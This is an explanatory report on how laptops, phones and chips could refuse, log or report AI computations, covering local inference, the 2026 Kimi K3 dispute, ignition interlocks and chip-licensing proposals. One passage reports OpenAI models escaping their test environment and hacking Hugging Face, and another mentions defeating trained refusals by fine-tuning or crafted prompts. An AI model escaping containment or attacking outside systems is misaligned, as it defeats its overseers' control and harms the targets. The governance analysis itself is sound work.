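# Blocking, logging and reporting: three ways a personal device could enforce limits on AI

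## Local AI and why enforcement might reach the device

Rules on artificial intelligence usually bind companies, such as AI developers and chip manufacturers. A government could instead place a limit in a device that a person owns, such as a laptop, phone or graphics card. The device could enforce the limit in three ways. It could refuse to carry out a forbidden computation (restriction). It could keep a record of what it computed, whether or not anyone reads it (monitoring). Or it could send information about its use to someone other than the user, usually an authority (reporting). A device that only refuses keeps no record and sends no message, but it is natural to suspect that it will eventually have to do both.

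The idea comes up because people can now download capable AI models and run them at home, where no company sees the request.

### Weights, memory and what runs where

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine what the model can do. To answer a question, a computer runs a process called inference, in which it turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights to produce the next word or piece of a word, and then repeats these steps for each one after that.

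A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, runs on the provider's servers, and customers use it through an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file. Anyone can then run it on hardware they own (Ferrari, 2026, *The best AI you can own is Chinese*). Running a model on one's own device is called local inference.

Running an AI model on a personal device takes a copy of the weights, a program to run them and enough memory to hold them. The program is free. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces the history of one such program, llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors, and desktop tools such as Ollama and LM Studio now depend on it. Memory is the harder requirement. For every new word, the computer has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor,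 and this often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Gerganov's program reduced the amount of data to store and move through quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. This loses some precision and sometimes lowers quality.

How much memory the weights need is a matter of multiplication:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A small model might have 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At 4 bits each they take up 3.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Kimi K3, a large model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. At 4 bits each they take up 1.4 terabytes, 400 times as much as the small model. A hobbyist can't shrink K3 to a quarter of its size in the same way because, according to Nvidia, its weights are already in a 4-bit format.

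All of K3's parameters have to stay within reach while it runs, even though only 104 billion of them, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each, are used to compute any one word. The model consists of 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them each time, but the next word may need different ones, as ZimaSpace's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally* points out. Working memory comes on top of the 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot's advice for serious use, quoted by Noqta, is a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips of AI data centres.

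Models between these two sizes matter most for rules on personal devices. In May 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia presented a chip for Windows laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory. Ferrari reports that more than thirty laptop models with the chip were due in the autumn, and that they could run AI models of roughly 120 billion parameters. By the formula, a model of that size needs 60 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in memory, but 240 at 16 bits, which does not. Such machines mostly get a second tier of smaller models, many of them compressed or derived from the big ones. Phones hold even smaller models, and some of these are narrow tools rather than general assistants. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal.

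The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones, but they do not fit on a laptop. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common index and found that on December 3, 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Someone restricted to a laptop is more than three months behind, but Raschka's figures do not measure how much more.

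That may not last, though, because small models are improving too. Lee and colleagues note that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many benchmarks at about a tenth of the size. A capability that needs a server room this year may need only a good laptop in a few years, and a government worried about that capability would have to plan for the change.

### The operator in between

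Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect requests, store them, or stop answering them altogether. There were examples of all three in 2026.

In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved sending real attack commands, and the providers could not tell a defender from an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A criminal could have downloaded the same model.

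An operator also has records. In January a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. Ferrari observes that OpenAI could comply because the conversations were stored on its servers.

The US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

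A developer can do none of this with a model on someone's own disk, because it receives no requests to filter or log and cannot switch the model off. A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but these are weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can get past them with fine-tuning (a little further training) or with prompts designed to defeat them.

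Companies still have some influence over local inference. Hugging Face took on the founding team of llama.cpp in February 2026, and chip makers write much of the code that lets the program use their hardware. These firms affect which models are easy to run, and Lee and colleagues argue that control has moved to them. But their influence comes before the model runs, and a person who already has a working copy of the program and the weights can keep using them offline.

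### The dispute of July 2026

Policymakers had known all this for years, but Kimi K3 made it urgent. Moonshot announced the model on July 16, and within a day Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as promised. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026).

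The debate in Washington was mainly about Chinese models and only secondarily about open weights. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered several measures the year before. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that American firms may supply only under licence. Another was an order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but K3 prompted officials to reconsider them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Moonshot denied this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of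 sanctions.

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, took the other side and accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. The accusation had some basis. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies had warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights. An industry letter from Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), then urged Washington not to prohibit open weights. OpenAI signed it, along with Nvidia, Meta, Google and many others, but Anthropic did not.

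Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that banning American businesses from using these models would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

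The letter's signatories conceded that weights, once released, are beyond the original developer's control, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei likewise wrote that nobody can withdraw them. The two sides disagreed about what to do before release and whom those measures should apply to.

Mozilla's September edition records that Washington "debated a ban and declined it." In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that the government had still not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, and was relying on procurement bans and support for American open models.

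### Where a limit can go

The proposals in that dispute and the rules governments have made apply at different points on the path from developer to user.

- At training, a government can try to keep a developer from building the model in the first place. Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation belongs here.
- At release, it can make publication depend on a test or an approval. China requires developers to pass screening by its Cyberspace Administration before they offer a model to the public, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes. The United States has a voluntary scheme under which, according to CEPA, laboratories give the authorities access 30 days before release. American regulators have no direct power over what a laboratory in Beijing publishes.
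- At hosting, it can stop companies from offering the model or an app built on it. Italy's regulator blocked the Chinese firm DeepSeek from processing Italians' data in 2025, and Germany's asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app.
- In the cloud, it can restrict who rents computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out a US rule, in force since November 19, that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, among other countries.
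- At chip sales, it can keep the hardware from certain buyers. The same rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.
- At the device, it can require the machine itself to refuse, record or report.

Suppose someone downloaded a 120-billion-parameter model last month and owns a laptop that can hold it. The model has already been trained and released. A host can delete its own copy, but not the one on the laptop. The owner doesn't rent from a cloud company and has already bought the chip. A legislature can forbid the use and punish it if it is discovered, but, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says of Kimi K3, a prohibition cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Of the six points, the device is the only one where limits could still be enforced on this person.

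The example works only if the laptop can run the model. Someone who has downloaded K3 itself has a 1.4-terabyte model and probably no hardware that can run it. They would have to buy or rent server hardware, so chip controls or cloud controls would apply again. For the very largest models, upstream controls (the limits at every point before the device) therefore still have some effect after publication. Khawam, among others, thinks export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. The case for enforcing limits on the device is strongest for models that are dangerous enough to worry about and small enough to run at home.

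None of these accounts of the 2026 debate describes a country that now requires device-level control of AI use. Just Security lists measures that US officials floated, from an emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions to warning letters and hostile congressional hearings, none of which operates inside a private computer. Ferrari, who writes about the gap that local models leave in Western controls, recommends disclosing a model's origins in software catalogues and testing models before sensitive use, but does not propose putting limits in laptops. Australia and several US agencies came closest to a device rule when they barred DeepSeek's app from official devices, but they were acting as employers deciding what could run on their own equipment. Because these accounts cover a dispute over Chinese models, mostly with a focus on Washington, and do not survey the world's statutes,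 they cannot rule out a device-level requirement elsewhere.

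## What separates restriction, monitoring and reporting

All three designs can begin when the owner of a laptop asks it to run an AI model and the laptop checks the request against a rule. They differ in what the device does with the result. A device that only restricts uses the result once and discards it, one that monitors writes it to storage, and one that reports sends it to someone else.

Let x stand for the computation and c(x) for the result of the check, either "permitted" or "forbidden". Then:

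- restriction: run x if c(x) = permitted, otherwise refuse
- monitoring: new storage = old storage + a record of x or c(x)
- reporting: a message about x or c(x) goes to someone other than the user

Of the three, only restriction strictly requires the device to judge computations, since a device can log or report all of them without judging any.

When it is unclear whether a design restricts, monitors or reports, it helps to compare two identical laptops, one asked for a permitted computation and the other for a forbidden one. If the laptops only restrict, an hour later they will have stored and sent the same things. If their storage differs, they monitor, and if their sent messages differ, they report. Files and messages that the owners' own programs produce, such as a saved chat, don't count, because they don't come from the device's enforcement of the limit.

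### The alcohol interlock

An alcohol ignition interlock can do all three. The driver blows into it before starting the car, and the engine stays off if the breath contains too much alcohol. Every US state has an interlock law for people convicted of drink-driving. *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, sets out how the devices should perform. States can adopt these voluntary specifications or write their own.

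One provision on blocking calls for tests at a limit of 0.02 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath, and the car must not start at or above that limit. NHTSA leaves manufacturers to certify their devices and states to decide whether the devices conform. The device is allowed some errors. The car may start once in 20 trials at 0.032 grams, and it may stay locked once in 20 trials at 0.008 grams, which is under the limit. The second error is a false positive, meaning that the device treats a permitted activity as forbidden.

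A separate provision requires the data logger to record every attempt to start the car, the outcome, the alcohol reading and any tampering, in order of date and time, including on sober trips. In one of NHTSA's sample logs, a driver with no alcohol on their breath tries to start the car at 9:51, has the engine running at 9:52, passes a second breath test at 9:56 and switches off at 10:32. The device needed only the first breath test to decide whether to block the car from starting, but the log also records when the person drove and for how long.

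The manufacturer must provide a way to download the log, but NHTSA does not name a recipient because it leaves interlock programmes to the states. NHTSA's *Interlock Data Utilization* describes how courts and agencies use the data to supervise offenders, punish them or make them keep the device longer. States, courts and interlock companies do not agree on what counts as a violation. Under AAMVA's *Ignition Interlock Model Legislation*, a draft law from the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, the authority must require "regular reporting by the person", so part of the duty to report can fall on the driver rather than the machine.

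European standards separate the functions too. *Alcohol interlocks* (2014), from CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical equipment, has one clause on blocking and another on "data memory, download and evaluation". Part 6, a supplement on data security, applies only in jurisdictions that decide it should.

NHTSA's specifications cover blocking and logging in separate provisions, but a device has to do both to conform. The two functions can still act at different moments. Interlocks require further breath tests while the engine is running, and in another sample log the driver fails one at 23:19 with a reading of 0.025, which would have kept the car from starting. The device gives a warning and logs the failure, but the engine runs until 0:47, almost an hour and a half later.

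### Eight combinations

Restriction, monitoring and reporting can each be on or off independently, so there are eight possible combinations. Some of the examples below are AI chip designs from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals by Samar Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester.

| Refuses | Records | Sends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | A laptop that runs any model its owner downloads |
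| yes | no | no | A microwave oven that won't start with its door open; a proposed cap on the speed of links between AI chips |
| no | yes | no | A car's odometer; the counters in Nvidia's H100 chip that track how many operations it performs |
| no | no | yes | A car horn that sounds when a driver fails an interlock's retest, taken by itself |
| yes | yes | no | An interlock between service visits; a proposed chip with a usage allowance that runs down as it computes |
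| yes | no | yes | A program that asks its publisher's server for permission each time it starts, and keeps no log |
| no | yes | yes | An interlock's retest, which leaves the engine running but goes into the downloaded log; proposed chip firmware that saves snapshots of a model during training and sends them to an inspector's server |
| yes | yes | yes | An interlock whose log goes to a court |

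The horn sends information about the driver to other people. An installer in Iowa told NHTSA that its technicians considered the horn the greatest deterrent to having a sober friend pass the first test. NHTSA left such alerts to the states.

Even if the device's own log is turned off, a log may still exist elsewhere. The publisher in the sixth example can store every request its server receives. A device that sends data without recording it may therefore give its user less privacy than one that records data without sending it, because someone else controls the machine that holds the record.

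Reporting sometimes depends on logging. A device can report a computation as it happens without storing anything, but it can report on last month's use only if it kept a record at the time.

A rule can also deliberately combine these functions, using blocking to make the driver hand over the log. In the test that NHTSA specifies for the service reminder, the interlock prompts the driver after 30 days to visit a service centre for maintenance and a data download. If the driver doesn't go within another seven days, the car won't start, even if the driver hasn't been drinking.

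### Borderline cases

A laptop that keeps an encrypted log still monitors its owner, even if nobody can currently read the log, because the file depends on what the owner did and anyone who later obtains the key can read it. If every copy of the key is gone, the entries are unreadable for as long as the encryption holds, but the file's size and dates could still show how often the owner used a model. To pass the test of the two laptops, the file would need a lost key, a fixed size and a fixed schedule, and it would then be useless as a log.

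A counter that stores only a total also monitors, though it reveals much less. If it reads 1,000 on Monday and 1,400 on Friday, the owner ran 400 computations in between, but the counter does not show what they were. Someone who reads it every minute can also tell when the owner ran them.

Restriction sometimes needs a little memory. If a car stalls, NHTSA's interlock has to let the driver restart it within three minutes without another breath test, so it must store the last pass for that long. After a failed test it imposes a wait, which also takes a timer. It makes sense to count such memory as part of restriction if the next decision needs it and the device then erases it. This is why the comparison of the two laptops allows an hour to go by. But if the driver switches off the engine after the device has called for a retest, the car will not start again until a technician clears the lock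 on a service call. Until then, the lock is a very small record, because anyone who finds the car in this state learns something about an earlier drive.

A message that contains only a yes or a no is still a report. How much it reveals depends on how rare the answer is:

information in bits = log₂(1 ÷ probability of the answer)

If one user in a million triggers a yes, a yes carries about 20 bits of information, enough to pick out one person among a million, while a no carries almost none. The recipient usually also learns which device sent the message and when.

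A notice to a parent or a manufacturer also counts as reporting, because the definition requires only that the recipient be someone other than the user. Who receives the notice matters a great deal for state power, but less than it may seem, because a court or a government can often demand data a company holds, as happened with OpenAI's stored conversations. Similarly, in schemes that scan phones for illegal images, a company may see a match before the police do.

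The hardest case is a refusal that the operator of a remote server can infer. Suppose a laptop contacts the server after every completed job but sends nothing when it refuses one. The operator can learn of the refusal from the missing message. This is reporting under the two-laptop test because the laptops' traffic differs, even though no message mentions a refusal. The designer can avoid it by having the laptop send the same traffic whether it completes or refuses a job, or send none at all.

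The chip with a usage allowance has a similar leak. Each time it requests a new allowance, the issuer learns that it has used up the last one. The issuer can then estimate how much the chip's owner computes, even if the chip stores only a running total and never sends it. Renewing the allowance on fixed dates, whether or not the chip has used it up, would avoid this.

### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about what software it is running. A laptop could attest, for example, that it has an unaltered copy of a blocking program. Like a report, the statement goes to an outsider, but both laptops in the comparison would send the same one, whatever their owners had asked for. An authority could confirm that the restriction was in place without learning which requests the program had refused.

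A location check can also restrict a chip without disclosing what it computes. Ansari describes proposals in which a chip answers coded challenges from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay before each answer shows the farthest the chip could be from that server. A chip that cannot prove its location may stop working. The answers do disclose where the chip is, and its owner might well object to that.

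Attestation becomes reporting when the device attests to a particular computation. If a certificate links an answer to the question, the model and the hardware that produced it, the recipient learns something about how the device was used. So a rule that requires attestation should specify what the device must attest to.

### Ansari's monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari's survey sorts chip proposals into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring produces evidence about what a system is doing. Verification gives outsiders grounds to trust that evidence. Enforcement intervenes to limit the system. A second paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), applies the same division to inference.

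These categories only partly overlap with restriction, monitoring and reporting. Ansari's monitoring category does not separate keeping a record from sending one. That suits hosted models, where the provider already holds any record, but on a laptop storing and sending are separate steps. His enforcement category is also broader than restriction, since it includes closing a customer's account. Verification, which includes attestation, has no counterpart among the three designs.

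For the inference paper, Ansari searched the documentation of four commercial providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) for evidence of twenty mechanisms and rated how ready each was.

| Group | Mechanism | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Usage accounting | Counts the pieces of text in each request and answer | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Workload classification | Infers the type of task from which of a model's experts are active | Near-term |
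| Monitoring | Reasoning and cache accounting | Counts hidden reasoning and reused text separately | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Distributed-inference monitoring | Tracks which region served a request | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Identity and tracing | Links requests to an account | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Power and cost monitoring | Measures the energy and cost of a request | Speculative |
| Verification | Enclave attestation | Shows that a model ran in a protected part of a chip | Near-term |
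| Verification | Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove that a certain model gave an answer, without revealing the model | Needs research |
| Verification | Output certificates | Tie an answer to its input, model and hardware | Needs research |
| Verification | Signed tool calls | Make later changes to a record of an AI agent's actions detectable | Deployable |
| Verification | Evaluation reports | Give the results of capability tests | Deployable |
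| Verification | Retrieval logs | Link an answer to the documents behind it | Deployable |
| Verification | Visible reasoning | Opens a model's written reasoning to inspection | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Licensing and access control | Admits only approved customers | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Output filtering | Blocks or changes forbidden answers | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Jurisdiction limits | Restrict where a model runs | Deployable |
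| Enforcement | Rate limits | Cap how much each customer can use | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Agent permissions | Restrict which actions an agent may take | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Sandboxing | Isolates the tools an agent uses | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Off-switch | Suspends a customer or withdraws a model | Deployable |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are "deployable", meaning only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, perhaps just for billing. Ansari separately assessed whether each mechanism would stop someone determined to get around it, considering developers, deployers (whoever runs the model), users and people who retrain models, each at three levels of capability. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against the least capable users, but none was adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure.

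These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person rated the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Only the first researcher rated resistance to adversaries.

Very little of this carries over to a personal computer. Ansari does not rate consumer hardware as a separate setting and treats it as a gap in the ratings' coverage. He writes that a model on a private machine with no network supervisor has "no shared monitoring substrate at all", and licensing and identity checks are much less effective when the platform is the user's own laptop. A person who runs a downloaded model is both its user and its deployer, and can also retrain it. The controls in the table mostly depend on a company holding at least one of those roles.

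Ansari proposes falling back on controls in the hardware. But his survey, which also covers twenty mechanisms, found that the most mature ones are administrative or work from outside the chip: cloud billing records, export controls and physical inspections. Metering and off-switches inside the chip still need research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The survey deals mainly with data-centre chips, so it does not show that a laptop maker could adopt the same designs.

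### Evaluating without recording

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari also writes that monitoring comes first because "enforcement and verification depend on monitoring evidence to operate." If true, this would undermine restriction as a separate design.

The claim that enforcement needs evidence is correct if "evidence" includes a result that lasts only as long as the decision to block or allow a computation. A device cannot selectively block forbidden computations without first working out which ones are forbidden. But most of the monitoring mechanisms in the table produce more durable evidence, such as a usage record or a log of requests linked to an account. The claim that enforcement needs such records is much less convincing.

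Ansari's own enforcement mechanisms differ in how much information they need. An output filter can read an answer and block it without keeping a record. A sandbox needs even less information, because it confines a program whatever the program does. A rate limit requires a count of recent requests, but the device can reset the count at the end of each period. Suspending a customer for misuse requires knowing what the customer did, which generally takes a record. The claim therefore holds for penalties, because they respond to past conduct, but not for refusals, which only require assessing the current request.

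A regulator can use laboratory tests instead of records to find out how accurately a device decides what to refuse. Testers following NHTSA's specifications measure how often an ignition interlock makes mistakes by feeding it air with a known amount of alcohol, which requires no data from drivers. A government could similarly test a blocking program for AI on a set of permitted and forbidden computations.

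However, laboratory tests cannot measure how many people bypass the device at home. In another test that NHTSA specifies, the tester hot-wires the car and starts the engine without giving a breath sample. Blocking has failed, but the device must log that the ignition came on without a breath test. An interlock that only blocked would have no record of this. NHTSA also requires seals that show when someone has disconnected the device from the ignition, but somebody has to inspect the car to find a broken seal.

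## How a device can refuse an AI computation

A device could refuse an AI computation based on how fast the machine computes and how many chips it combines, how much work it has done since somebody last approved it, which program and model it is loading, what the prompt and the answer contain, or whether the developer encrypted the model for that particular chip. Each criterion produces a different kind of refusal, and some require the device to monitor its owner's activity far more closely than others.

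Most of the detailed designs are for data-centre chips, because their designers want to control the training of the largest models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules could cover them without affecting almost all other computing. A rule for laptops and graphics cards lacks that advantage, and several of the designs work badly or not at all on a home computer.

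### Caps on speed and on joined chips

Training a very large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a limit on the connections between chips limits what anyone can train. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions of this limit. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer groups chips so that they exchange data quickly with each other and only slowly with anything outside the group. With an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of every chip it connects to, and refuses connections beyond a maximum number. A regulator or another trusted body can change the maximum.

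Neither version needs information about the computation itself, only about which other chips a chip connects to and how much data passes between them. The manufacturer settles the limits of a fixed set once, at the factory, which makes a broken chip hard to replace. An adjustable cap needs somebody to authorise each change, and the chips have to check the current cap periodically.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to pause the training of dangerous models. Their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cites an estimate that a fixed set needs less than a year of research. The quickest versions use slow cables and physical separation inside a data centre, which inspectors can check. Limits built into the chips would probably take several years. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that the approach will stay useful for long, because researchers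 at Google DeepMind have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

A cap on connections between devices wouldn't affect a laptop running a model that fits in its own memory. It would affect someone who combines machines to run a bigger model. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fill 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, so a limit of eight connected cards would prevent this. A limit on bandwidth alone might not prevent it, because during inference each card can compute its share of the model and pass on a small intermediate result, which requires transferring much less data than training does. A government could also cap the speed of the laptop's own chip, but that would slow down games and video editing as well as AI.

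### Licences that run out

An operating licence is a permission that a chip needs to keep working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version called offline licensing, which also works for chips with no internet connection. The regulator issues a small file for each chip, containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip holds the matching public key and uses it to check that the regulator issued the licence and that nobody has changed it since.

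The chip then works through these steps:

1. When it starts, it looks for a licence with its own identity number, a valid signature and a licence number higher than any it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the same file twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

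Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under eight days.

The expiry makes this a dependable off-switch. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip. The owner can therefore block a command to stop, but cannot produce a renewal without the regulator's signature.

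To enforce a licence, the chip has to measure how much it computes, but it doesn't have to identify what it is computing. This hardly matters in a data centre that runs only AI. On a home computer, however, playing a game uses up the allowance just as running a language model does. O'Gara and colleagues list narrower things to meter, including matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of an AI model's work. But games use AI too, so they could still use up some of the allowance. Nvidia, for example, advertises its gaming cards partly on their AI-accelerated upscaling of images.

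Switching a laptop off causes another problem, because in Petrie's simplest design the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers down. Someone who shuts down every night would start a new licence every morning. The tamper-resistant memory that records used licences may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence took one bit, a laptop with 100 spare bits would run out in little more than three months. Better memory would solve this. For chips without it, Petrie proposes requesting fresh authorisation from the regulator each time they start. The regulator would then learn roughly when people use their machines, though not what they use them for.

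The scheme depends on the regulator signing licences and the manufacturer signing the chip's firmware. Without the firmware signature, an owner could install altered firmware that removes the licence check. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences to anyone, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that manufacturers could add licensing to existing data-centre chips within a year through a firmware update, and cited an estimate of two to four years for more secure hardware. Nvidia's H100 already appeared to have the necessary security features. Al Ramiah and colleagues repeat the one-year figure but rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low. The one-year estimate now looks optimistic, since Ansari's 2026 survey still classed metering inside the chip as research and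 development. Intel already sells a milder form of licensing, called On Demand, which unlocks extra functions in its server processors.

### Lists of approved software

A device with an allowlist refuses to run anything that isn't on the list. On a mailing list of the IETF, an internet standards body, Hallam-Baker (2023) called this approach "default deny" and contrasted it with systems that look for bad content.

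Apple's Mac computers include an allowlist called Gatekeeper. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* explains that a Mac checks that a program from outside the App Store comes from an identified developer and that nobody has altered it since the developer signed it. By default, the Mac also checks that Apple has scanned the program for malware, which Apple calls notarisation. These checks use a fingerprint of the program (a short number computed from the file, which changes if the file does), a signature on the fingerprint and a key to check the signature, so the Mac doesn't need to look at what the user types.

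Owners can override Gatekeeper for a particular program or disable it, unless an organisation manages the machine, according to Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection*. Vittorio Bertola, who works for the software company Open-Xchange, complained in the IETF discussion that a Mac had refused to run the compression program rar, and that allowing it took seven clicks deep in the settings. A government that used an allowlist to enforce a limit on AI would have to remove the override, because otherwise anyone could bypass the limit.

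The list would also have to include models, because an approved program for running AI could load any weights the owner had downloaded. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign a particular model with particular safeguards as "safe", so that chips would always run it. However, a fingerprint identifies one exact file, so each time someone fine-tunes a model, or quantizes it from 16 bits to 4, the new version needs its own signature. Petrie and colleagues also warn against approvals that nobody can withdraw, since a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release.

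The larger drawback is the restriction on programming. If owners can write and run their own programs, they can write one that runs an unapproved model, so a strict allowlist has to cover their own code as well. Petrie and colleagues imagine a world where most inference chips run only signed models and common workloads, and people apply for a licence to do general-purpose computing. That could suit a company whose chips serve one chatbot all day, but laptop owners would need a licence for ordinary programming.

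Signature checking is mature, and personal computers use it every day on programs and on the firmware that starts the machine. Nobody has yet built the rest of the system, which would need a body that reviews models, a list that is updated as new versions appear, and a laptop that checks model files against the list.

### Blocklists and classifiers

A device with a blocklist runs everything except what is on the list. If the list consists of fingerprints of model files, it is easy to evade, because changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint that is not on the list. An allowlist would refuse the altered file.

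A classifier estimates which category a computation belongs to, so it does not need an exact match. O'Gara and colleagues describe classifiers based on how the hardware behaves. Training a frontier model, for example, keeps many chips running steadily near their peak and exchanging data in recognisable patterns. Such signals can separate AI from other work, or training from inference, without revealing the content. They are much less useful for enforcing a rule about what people do with a model at home, because a laptop runs the same arithmetic on the same weights whether someone is using the model to write a wedding speech or malware.

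To tell those two apart, a classifier has to read the prompts or the answers. Companies that host models already filter text this way on their own servers. On a personal computer, the filter is hard to place. The program that runs the model handles the text, but if that program is open-source, like llama.cpp, the owner can use a copy without the filter. The chip is much harder to alter, but it receives mostly numbers, so its firmware would need each model's method of turning words into numbers before it could read the text.

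Someone also has to keep improving the classifier as people find wordings it misses, and send each new version to every device. The classifier will sometimes refuse permitted requests, which harms the owner more if the device also reports them.

Nvidia once sold millions of people graphics cards that could recognise an unwanted computation and slow it down. No source in this report describes a government that requires personal computers to filter prompts.

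### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 Nvidia wanted its new graphics cards to go to gamers, but cryptocurrency miners were competing for them. Ethereum miners earned coins by having their cards repeat one calculation as fast as possible, and a card's speed at this is its hash rate. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver software for the RTX 3060 card would detect specific features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50%. Nvidia launched a separate line of processors for miners at the same time, so it also had a commercial reason to keep the two groups of customers apart.

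The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25. In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which were labeled "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed.

The limiter held for a little over 14 months at most. On May 7, 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could fully unlock some of the cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* said that miners could eventually bypass the limiter mostly, if not entirely. Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022, which removed the reason for the limiter. In October, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate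 Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia had apparently dropped it from its latest driver without announcing it, and that one owner's card had begun mining at twice its usual speed.

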